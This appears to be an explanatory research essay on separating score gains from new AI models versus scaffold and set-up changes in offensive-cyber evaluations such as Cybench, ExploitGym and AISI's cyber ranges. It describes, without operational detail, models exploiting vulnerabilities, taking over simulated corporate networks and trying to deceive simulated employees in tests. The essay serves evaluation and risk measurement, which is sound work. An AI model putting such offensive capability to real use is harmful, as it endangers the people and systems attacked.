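# Separating gains from new models and gains within one model in evaluations of offensive cyber capability

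## What is being compared when a hacking-test score rises?

Tests of offensive cyber capability measure how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems under controlled conditions. AI developers run them before releasing a model, governments run them to judge risk, and universities and specialist firms write many of the tasks. Scores have risen steeply since 2024. One of the sharpest rises appears in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a post by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the hardest tier of Irregular's private challenges, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn.

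Every score on a hacking test comes from a particular model using particular software, with a limit on how long it may work and a rule for what counts as success. Changing any of these can change the score, whether or not the model has become more capable. The slope of a curve that plots these scores over time may therefore not show how fast AI is learning to hack.

### The tests

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of assessment: capture-the-flag exercises, quizzes on security knowledge, cyber ranges, studies of how much AI helps a human user, and forecasts. Most published comparisons of models use capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges, and newer tests that focus on exploit development.

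A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle that is solved by finding a secret string, the flag, hidden inside it. The best-known public collection for AI models is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which has 40 tasks from four competitions for human teams. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). Their difficulty is measured by how long the first human team took to solve each one in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

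In exploit-development tasks, the flaw is already known. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a vulnerable program and an input that triggers its flaw. The model must turn that input into an exploit that runs code the attacker has no right to run. The 898 problems all come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and in the core of Linux. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that a single pass or fail hides where a model got stuck. They split the work on 41 V8 flaws into 16 separately checked achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

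A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which runs from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is more realistic, with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees whom a model can try to deceive.

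Progress on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models scored close to the maximum even on tasks the company rated as hard, while no model had solved any of the company's scenarios.

### One run, step by step

A language model only produces text. To act on a computer it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, feeds back results and manages its memory. Some sources call this a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an "agent" is testing the scaffold and the model together.

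Take the Cybench task MOTP, which concerns a website with a one-time-password login. The prompt names the site's address and lists its source files, in which a dummy string stands where the live site has the real flag. The model replies with some reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs that command on a machine stocked with security tools and hands back the output, and the model reads it and replies again. Zhang and colleagues write the loop as three operations:

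1. Act: from its memory *m*, the model produces a response *r* containing an action *a*.
2. Execute: the system carries out *a* on the test machine and returns an observation *o*.
3. Update: *r* and *o* enter the memory for the next round.

The model does only the first. In the 2024 experiments, the memory held the original prompt and the last three exchanges, so a clue from the fifth round was gone by the ninth unless the model had copied it forward in its notes. The researchers chose that rule, and it did not depend on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

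The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds and, for most models, 2,000 tokens of output per reply (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word). OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing under that limit, so Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768 tokens. The checker records a 1 if the model submits the right string and a 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues also have another AI agent read the record of the run to confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

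Tests limit attempts in different ways. A token budget caps the text that a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI sets this at 2.5 million tokens for its short tasks and up to 100 million for its ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the 2.5 million limit deliberately understates what models can do, to keep results comparable over time. Wang and colleagues instead set a two-hour time limit. Lee and Brumley count turns and allow 300, because they think a time limit is unfair to a model whose provider is slow that day and a spending limit is unfair to one whose tokens are expensive. They have a point about time limits, since the average number of calls to the model in ExploitGym ranged from 54 to 444 within the same two hours.

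A score can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model may fail a task once and solve it the next time, so testers repeat the run. They may report the average success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts (pass@k), and these can differ widely. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a 10% chance per attempt becomes a 65% chance over ten attempts.

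A model's published score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 76.5% of Cybench with ten attempts per task. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document Anthropic published with that model, reports a pass@1 (the success rate with a single attempt) of 60% for the same Sonnet 4.5. The two task sets differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra attempts.

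The set-up consists of the scaffold, tools, prompt, token budget and number of attempts. Elicitation means adjusting the set-up to get the best performance the model is capable of. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as a weak model's.

### Four changes that raise the same number

The simplest reason the best score to date rises is that a new model has taken the lead. On "The Last Ones", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, averaged 22 in AISI's tests. This is a comparison of model generations, meaning models from different release periods. Such comparisons show how much the best available system has improved, and the new leader may come from a different developer and share nothing with the old one.

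A score can also rise because a developer releases a new model in a model line, meaning the successive models it sells under one family name. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 54 working exploits on ExploitGym, and its successor, GPT-5.5, produced 120. Both ran in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, under the same two-hour limit.

A developer can replace a model's checkpoint, which is one saved version of its weights, without renaming the product. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. The first had completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one did so in 6 of 10. The newer one also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, chance alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6. Still, AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

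Finally, a score can rise because somebody improves the set-up while the model's weights stay the same. In the original Cybench experiments, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues took the best of three. With three attempts each, a scaffold with fuller terminal access raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o from 17.5% to 10%. Claude's gain of 2.5 points is one task out of 40. Lee and Brumley report that, on one V8 flaw, GPT-5.5 took control of the program's flow in their uniform set-up but ran arbitrary code only in OpenAI's own scaffold.

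The term "within-model improvement" covers a later release in the same line, a later checkpoint and a better set-up, so a claim that uses it is hard to assess until one knows which is meant. Only a better set-up leaves the model itself unchanged. Product names are a poor guide to how much a developer retrained a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces the model as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8", and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the same wording about Sonnet 4.6. Neither description settles whether the new whole number marks a model that Anthropic trained from scratch or one that it trained further from existing weights. The name can also stay the same when the weights change, as it did for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

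### What Irregular's curve supports

Irregular's private challenges, called Atomic Tasks, each test one basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or exploiting a compiled program. The company sorts them into tiers using a difficulty scale named SOLVE. Anthropic uses the same scale and estimates that an easy task takes one expert under an hour and a half and a hard one well over four hours, but warns that these times are very rough.

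The tasks within each tier stayed the same throughout, so the test did not get easier. They are also private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Every model in the data was publicly available. The curve therefore supports the fairly strong claim that, with the best public models and tooling like Irregular's, a tester could solve almost none of the hard tier in the first half of 2025 but most of it in late autumn. That may be all that matters to someone defending a network, since an attacker can use a new model and a new scaffold at once.

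Irregular's results do not show how fast any model improved, as Irregular acknowledges. The points come from different dates, model generations and scaffolds, and Irregular attributes the late rise to a mixture of better reasoning, training data and tooling. The post includes no result for a mid-2025 model in the autumn scaffold, or for an autumn model in the old one. Without such results, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

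Each point is the mean score of the most capable models at the time, so it can change when the group changes. Suppose the group has two models, one solving 60% of the tasks and the other 20%, for a mean of 40%. If the weaker model is dropped because it no longer counts as leading, the mean rises to 60% although neither model has improved. There is no sign that this explains much of a climb from near zero, but it could easily distort the size of the change between any two consecutive points.

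The sudden rise in hard-tier scores may also reflect a gradual gain in the underlying skills. Hard tasks require a model to chain several vulnerabilities together, and one failure breaks the chain. If a task has five steps and the model gets each right half the time, it finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it finishes 59%. Scores in the easy and medium tiers rose steadily over the same eighteen months, which fits this explanation without proving it. Partial credit of the kind that Lee and Brumley give would help distinguish a gradual gain from a sudden one. So would details that the post omits, including the number of hard tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts.

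### The Cybench record

Alongside its private results, Irregular cites public Cybench scores, which rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Both figures are "unguided", which on the Cybench leaderboard means that the model solved the task without the intermediate questions the benchmark can supply as guidance.

The 10% starting point matches Claude 3 Opus's score in the original paper, which appeared in August 2024, so "early 2024" must refer to the model's release, not its testing. The 82% end point matches the pass@1 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had a code editor, a terminal that could run several sessions at once and a full kit of security tools, in place of the 15 rounds and three-exchange memory of the 2024 set-up. Both the model and the set-up had changed, as in Irregular's curve.

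The list of tasks had also changed. Many of the later points come from developers' own system cards, and developers often run only part of the benchmark. The summary page *Cybench*, which covers Anthropic's more recent results, gives scores on an even smaller set of tasks.

| Model | Tasks run | Scoring | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40 | one attempt | 10% | Zhang and colleagues |
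| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37 | at least once in ten | 35.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | at least once in ten | 76.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | average single attempt | 60% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | average single attempt | 82% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | average single attempt | 89% | *Cybench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | average single attempt | 100% | *Cybench* |

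Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, at 82% and at 89%, with no new release in between. The shorter task list alone could explain the increase. An average of 82% on 39 tasks is about 32 solved, and 89% on 35 tasks is about 31. If the 35 tasks are all among the 39, dropping four that the model nearly always failed would produce the whole seven-point gain. Anthropic may also have changed the set-up, and the two percentages are not enough to determine what caused the gain.

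The rise from 10% to 82% is too large to be explained by which three or five tasks were left out. However, a note on the Cybench chart that Irregular reproduces says its compilers lowered some older scores because of contamination, where test material had leaked into a model's training data. Smaller gaps deserve more suspicion, particularly those between neighbouring points from different developers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35 tasks in every attempt, so the benchmark can no longer show gains from a more capable model or from the same model in a better scaffold.

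## How can a rise be divided between the model and everything else?

To divide a rise between the model and the set-up, a tester needs the two results that Irregular's post leaves out: the old model's score in the new set-up and the new model's score in the old one. A test that runs every model in every set-up has a crossed (or factorial) design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the smallest valid test of where a gain came from crosses two models with two harnesses (scaffolds). The tasks, test machines, scoring and stopping rules must stay the same throughout.

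Few researchers run such tests. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) points out that studies routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely measure how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

### Two models in two set-ups

Suppose a test produces these invented results:

| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
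| New model | 50% | 80% |

A chart of progress would probably show only the 20% and the 80%, a rise of 60 points. The model's share of that rise depends on whether the model or the set-up is changed first. Changing the set-up first takes the score from 20% to 35%, and changing the model then takes it to 80%, so the model accounts for 45 points. Changing the model first takes the score from 20% to 50%, and changing the set-up then takes it to 80%, so the model accounts for 30 points. Neither order is more correct, so someone with an interest in crediting the model or the scaffold can choose the order that favours it.

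The answers differ because the new set-up adds 15 points to the old model's score but 30 points to the new model's. That 15-point difference is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when model and set-up change together. If *a* is the old model in the old set-up, *b* the old model in the new set-up, *c* the new model in the old set-up and *d* the new model in the new set-up, then:

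Interaction = *d* − *b* − *c* + *a* = 80 − 35 − 50 + 20 = 15

If the separate gains added up, the fourth score would be 20 + 15 + 30 = 65%, but it is 80%.

Interactions like this are plausible because a better set-up often helps only a model that can use it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of one model between 5 and 20 minutes for each of several scientific tasks. With more time, the largest model finished more runs and scored better on those it finished. The two smaller models also finished more runs, but their scores fell.

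In an extreme case, almost the whole effect comes from the interaction between two changes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studied a data-extraction test in which the scaffold made all the important decisions and the scorer never compared the answer with the correct records. Seven models tied on this test. Improving only the scorer left them tied, and letting the models make the decisions did not clearly separate them under the old scorer. Clear differences appeared only after the researchers made both changes, so testing each change alone could have led them to conclude that neither mattered.

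### Averaging the two orders

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average the results from both. This gives the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Each player gets the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. In the example, the model gets (45 + 30) / 2 = 37.5 points and the set-up gets (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points, which add up to the full 60.

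Giving each factor its gain alone plus half the interaction produces the same figures, 37.5 for the model (30 + 7.5) and 22.5 for the set-up (15 + 7.5). The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the four results shows that half the interaction belongs to the model.

The method extends to more factors, so a tester can separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the token budget instead of treating the set-up as one block. With *n* factors, each either old or new, there are 2^*n* combinations to run, so three factors need eight and five need 32. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. Running that many would be expensive on a cyber range where a single attempt may use 100 million tokens.

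A Shapley value can mislead if it appears without the results behind it. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles and hands them, singly and in combination, to a version of the model with extra training. For one small Llama model, handing over the reasoning role alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, yet the Shapley value for reasoning was 10.3, because nearly all of its contribution came in combination with other roles. Someone who saw only the 10.3 might upgrade reasoning alone and gain almost nothing. Testers should therefore publish the score for every assignment of roles alongside the Shapley values.

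### Percentage points or odds

The 65% prediction comes from adding gains in percentage points, which cannot always work because scores cannot exceed 100%. If an old model scores 50%, and either a new set-up or a new model alone would raise that to 80%, adding the two 30-point gains gives a predicted score of 110%.

Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and adding them is the same as multiplying odds.

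| | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old set-up | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Old model, new set-up | 35% | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| New model, old set-up | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| New model, new set-up | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |

In log-odds, the new set-up adds 0.77 to the old model's score, and the new model adds 1.39. Adding both gains to the starting value of −1.39 gives 0.77, so the predicted fourth score is 68%, compared with 65% when the gains are added in points. The actual score of 80% is higher than both predictions, so the interaction is positive on either scale. The Shapley split is similar on both scales, attributing 61% of the rise in log-odds and 62.5% of the rise in points to the model.

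Whether two changes seem to help or hinder each other can depend on the scale. If a test score is 10% at the start, 20% with either change alone and 33% with both, adding the gains in percentage points predicts 30%, so the changes seem to reinforce each other. Adding them in log-odds predicts 36%, so they seem to interfere with each other. A claim that a new model "makes better use" of a scaffold may therefore depend entirely on the choice of scale.

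Percentage points suit questions about how many more tasks a system will solve. Log-odds are better for claims about underlying skill, because the same improvement in skill moves a score much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. In the simplest version of item response theory, a method from educational testing, the log-odds of solving a task equal the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty. This equation applies to individual tasks and does not hold exactly for an average over easy and hard ones.

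Log-odds are also unreliable near the ends of the scale, and many hacking tests start with scores near zero. A score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the count, which gives log-odds of −3.7 for a model that solved none of 20 tasks and −5.3 for one that solved none of 100. This difference comes only from the number of tasks, yet it is larger than the new model's entire gain in the old set-up in the example above. Points are safer for a rise that starts near zero, like the one on Irregular's hard tier.

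### When the pool of models changes

The crossed design compares two specific models. A curve that averages the leading models, such as Irregular's, can also move when a model joins or leaves the group.

Economists have the same problem with productivity. An industry's average can rise because existing factories improve, because better ones open or because poor ones close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, use a decomposition that separates these. Let *P*₀ be the average at the start, *p*₀ and *p*₁ a member's scores at the start and end, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ its weights in the average. The contributions are:

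- For a continuing member, *s*₀ × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).
- For an entering member, *s*₁ × (*p*₁ − *P*₀).
- For a leaving member, *s*₀ × (*P*₀ − *p*₀).
- For a continuing member whose weight changes, a further (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*p*₀ − *P*₀) and (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose a pool starts with two models that score 30% and 20%. The first model's developer updates it, raising its score to 40%, the second model leaves, and a third enters with a score of 60%. The average rises from 25% to 50%. Each model counts for half of the average while it is in the pool, so the weight terms are zero.

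| | Start | End | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (updated) | 30% | 40% | ½ × (40 − 30) = 5 |
| Second model (leaves) | 20% | none | ½ × (25 − 20) = 2.5 |
| Third model (enters) | none | 60% | ½ × (60 − 25) = 17.5 |
| Average | 25% | 50% | 25 |

Only a fifth of the rise comes from a model improving. The second model's departure also raised the average, because that model scored below average. If a leading model had left instead, the average would have fallen.

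This split also depends on a convention. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) argue that comparing newcomers with the old average biases the entry and exit terms. They found the bias substantial in five years of Slovenian manufacturing data. Their method instead compares entering and leaving members with the continuing ones at the same date. For the pool above, this gives 10 points for the update (40 − 30), 10 for entry (½ × (60 − 40)) and 5 for exit (½ × (30 − 20)).

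The update therefore raised scores by either 5 points or 10, depending on which models are averaged. If the pool had kept its two original members, the average would have risen by 5 points, from 25% to 30%. The models that stayed in the pool improved by 10 points on average, which is the better measure of how fast existing models are improving.

Melitz and Polanec's method is also easier to interpret when the pool changes size. In the earlier group, with models at 60% and 20%, dropping the weaker one raises the average from 40% to 60%. Foster and colleagues' formula attributes 10 points to the departure and 10 to the extra weight of the remaining model. Melitz and Polanec's attributes all 20 to the departure, which was the only change. Foster and colleagues acknowledge in their chapter's abstract that results about reallocation between businesses are somewhat sensitive to the choice of method.

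The contribution of entry can also change over time. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2015) applied the older decomposition to factories in Chile and Korea and found that entry and exit made up a larger share of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. Likewise, the share of gains due to new models in one period of AI progress may not hold in the next.

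Neither decomposition separates the effect of a model from the effect of its set-up. If the third model scored 60% in a new scaffold and would have scored 45% in the old one, then 7.5 of the 17.5 points credited to its entry depend on the scaffold. Measuring that share requires testing the new model in the old scaffold too. A curve that plots only the best score is equivalent to a pool with one model, so whenever a new model takes the lead, the whole rise counts as entry.

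### Shares of variance

Studies with many models and scaffolds often have no "before" and "after", because all the systems date from about the same time. Their researchers ask how much of the variation in scores goes with the model and how much with the scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

Score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

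The model effect is a model's average score over all harnesses minus the overall mean, and the harness effect is a harness's average score over all models minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of a model-harness pair's average score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. The last term is a run's score minus the average for its pair. If every model runs equally often in every harness, squaring each term, adding up the squares over all runs and dividing each sum by the total squared deviation from the overall mean gives four shares that sum to 100%.

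In the two-by-two example, the overall mean is 46.25%. The old model averages 27.5% and the new one 65%, so the model effects are ±18.75 points. The set-up effects are ±11.25 points, and the interaction term adds or subtracts 3.75 points in each cell, a quarter of the 15 points calculated earlier. When these effects are squared, the model accounts for 71% of the variance, the set-up for 26% and the interaction for 3%.

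The gap between the two models' averages is 37.5 points, which equals the model's Shapley value. But the model accounts for 71% of the variance and only 62.5% of the rise, because variance squares the effects and so exaggerates the larger one. The distortion is worse for the interaction, which makes up a quarter of the 60-point rise but only 3% of the variance. An interaction with a small share of the variance can therefore still matter a great deal in practice.

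Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. These shares depend on which models and harnesses are included. On questions about long patient histories, for example, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, and 1.45 times as much when only three were.

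Zhang, Xu and colleagues report a much higher ratio, 7.8, from a test of software repair. Each score below is the average of two runs on 100 tasks.

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Applying Wang, Zhao and Ding's formula to these averages gives about 88% of the variance to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction. All three shares include some run-to-run noise. The design made a large harness share likely, because the researchers picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They say the ratio is not universal.

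Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the model mattered far more than the harness. They tested eight models, from small, cheap ones to the leading models of early 2026, on 54 benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each benchmark its own starting level and treats those levels as draws from a common distribution. The model and harness coefficients then show how far a score tends to be above or below that level. The model coefficients spanned 45 percentage points from lowest to highest and the harness coefficients about 9, a ratio of 5.2.

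The two studies are compatible, since one compared similar models in very different harnesses and the other compared very different models in four established harnesses. Also, the 7.8 is a ratio of variances (about 2.8 in standard deviations), while the 5.2 is a ratio of ranges. In a hacking test, how much the scaffold matters will depend on whether the models are a few weeks or two years apart, so a general figure is of little use.

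Interaction terms for individual pairs also depend on the rest of the pool. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates them only on a "balanced panel", in which the same models and harnesses appear in every combination on every benchmark. Even on a balanced panel, the terms can change when models or harnesses are added or removed. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, removing one model reduced the interaction term for another model and its harness from 4.62 points to 1.92, although nothing about that pair had changed.

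### How many runs are enough

Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of their tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Five runs still left wide margins of error. The 18% in *MedicalHarness* is lower partly because it describes scores averaged over a group of tasks, which cancels much of the random variation on each one.

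A tester needs four times as many runs to measure the interaction as precisely as the Shapley value. If the four scores in a two-by-two grid have independent errors, each with a standard error of *s*, the Shapley value also has a standard error of *s*, while the interaction has a standard error of 2*s*. Halving a standard error requires quadrupling the number of runs.

For a test with *T* tasks and *R* runs per task, *s* is the square root of *w* / (*TR*). Here *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, where *p* is the model's chance of solving a task in one run. If every task is either certain or hopeless, *w* is zero and one run is enough. If every task is a coin toss, *w* is 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many runs per cell:

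*R* = 31.4 × *w* / (*T* × Δ²)

| Test | Interaction | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, *w* = 0.1 | 15 points | 4 |
| 40 tasks, *w* = 0.1 | 5 points | 32 |
| One pass-or-fail cyber range, *w* = 0.25 | 30 points | 88 |
| One pass-or-fail cyber range, *w* = 0.25 | 15 points | about 350 |

A handful of runs on a test of Cybench's size could therefore reveal the 15-point interaction in the example. The scaffold studies above used two to five runs per configuration, which is reasonable for large effects on dozens of tasks. On a single range, the ten attempts that AISI gave each checkpoint of Mythos Preview would be far too few. Counting completed steps instead of complete attacks would help, because each attempt would then provide more information than whether the whole attack succeeded.

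Repeating the runs reduces only the random variation within the chosen tasks. A claim about hacking in general also has to allow for the chance that other tasks would have given a different result. If the interaction varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 points, its average over 40 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, however often the tester repeats them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by drawing 2,000 random samples of tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculating everything for each sample. They keep all the results for a task together, so every model and harness is compared on the same tasks.

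With too few runs, an interaction can also appear where none exists, because chance alone will keep four noisy scores from adding up exactly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that partial eta-squared, a common measure of interaction size, tends to be too high in small grids. They recommend publishing it with a margin of error and a count of how often two models swap ranks when the harness changes.

### When a result is missing

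Most published records contain only two corners of the grid, the old model in the old set-up and the new model in the new one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), in which the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points, calls such a comparison "close to uninterpretable as a model comparison". In the example, the end points are 20% and 80%, so the model's Shapley value is 30 + (*c* − *b*) / 2. If neither change ever lowers a score, the missing results *b* and *c* can each be anything from 20% to 80%, so the model's part of the rise can be anything from 0 to all 60 points.

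The new model's score in the old set-up is usually the easier one to obtain, if somebody kept the old scaffold, tasks and limits. Once a tester knows this score is 50%, the model's part must lie between 15 and 45 points. But the old set-up may not suit the new model. An output limit as tight as the one that hampered o1-preview on Cybench would lower the new model's score and make the set-up's contribution look larger than it was.

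The old model's score in the new set-up may be impossible to obtain because the developer has retired the model. That score is needed to measure the interaction between model and set-up, so estimating it by assuming no interaction can give the wrong split. In the example, this assumption gives a score of 50%, whether the calculation uses points or log-odds, and divides the rise equally between model and set-up. The true score was 35%, so the correct split was 37.5 points for the model and 22.5 for the set-up.

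A better approach is to run a similar model in both set-ups. An open-weight model is convenient because anyone with a copy can keep running it. If it and the retired model both scored about 20% in the old set-up, and it gains 12 points in the new one, 32% is a reasonable guess for the retired model. But models with the same score can respond very differently to a change in set-up. On Cybench, fuller terminal access slightly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o. It is safer to try several substitutes and publish the range of estimates.

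A mixed-effects regression does something similar with more data. Shi and colleagues ran only 16 of the 32 possible pairs of eight models and four harnesses. Each model ran in Terminus-2, which works with models from any developer, and in its own developer's harness. Because every model ran in Terminus-2, the regression can estimate an effect for each of the other harnesses. Claude never ran in OpenAI's Codex, however, so predicting that pair's result from the separate model and harness coefficients would again assume no interaction.

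If the only change was a larger token budget, records of the old attempts can sometimes narrow the range. An attempt that ended before reaching the old limit would probably have ended the same way under a higher one, unless the model was given the limit and adjusted its token use to fit. Suppose the old model solved 20% of its tasks and ran out of tokens on another 15%. A larger budget could then have raised its score to 35% at most. This method does not work for a new scaffold, which can change an attempt from the first step.

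The problem is much easier to prevent than to fix afterwards. A tester who adopts a new set-up can run the old model in it while the developer still offers that model. The tester can also keep the old scaffold and task files and use them to test the next model.

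## How much do newer models gain when the set-up stays the same?

Running a new model in an old set-up gives one of the two scores missing from most published records. AISI has made such comparisons since 2023, and Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench partly to make them possible.

### How AISI measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI calculates it from what it calls its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation:

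1. Each task gets a time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the tasks in a simple scaffold, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.
4. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. The slope of the curve gives the doubling time.

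The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect the model to succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert that long, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite.

The third step relies on a logistic fit, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In such fits, the log-odds of success usually fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Suppose a model has even odds on two-hour tasks, and its odds halve whenever the length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. If every model's odds fall at the same rate, both horizons double at the same pace. That is consistent with AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time at either success rate.

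Like the token cap, the simple scaffold keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. AISI also needs the cap to calculate a horizon at all, because recent models succeed too often without it.

### From 8 months to 4.7

By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, with the newer figure measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. AISI made the two estimates only three months apart. Each fit uses few models, so a handful of new results can change the slope considerably, and AISI does not say whether both fits start from the same date.

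AISI recalculated the February figure, leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of between 7.6 and 5.3 a year. This is decent evidence that the trend up to February did not depend on a single release.

Leaving out models cannot reveal errors in the tasks, because all the models share the same tasks. If experts overestimated every task's length by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would still be correct. If they overestimated only the long tasks, the newest models' horizons would be too long and the doubling time too short. AISI cannot rule out the second possibility because it has few measured human times for its longest tasks.

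METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. METR's tasks differ from AISI's, so the fast growth is probably not caused by AISI's choice of tasks. But the two organisations tested many of the same models, so their agreement is weak evidence about models that neither of them tested.

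The doubling time also depends on the token cap. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by over a third. Using the same set-up for every model makes them comparable with one another, but the measured rate of progress can vary with the set-up chosen.

### Why six long tasks cannot place the newest models

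Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above the February trend. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. GPT-5.5 therefore had the skill for the sixth task but needed more tokens, which shows that a time horizon measured under a cap partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens.

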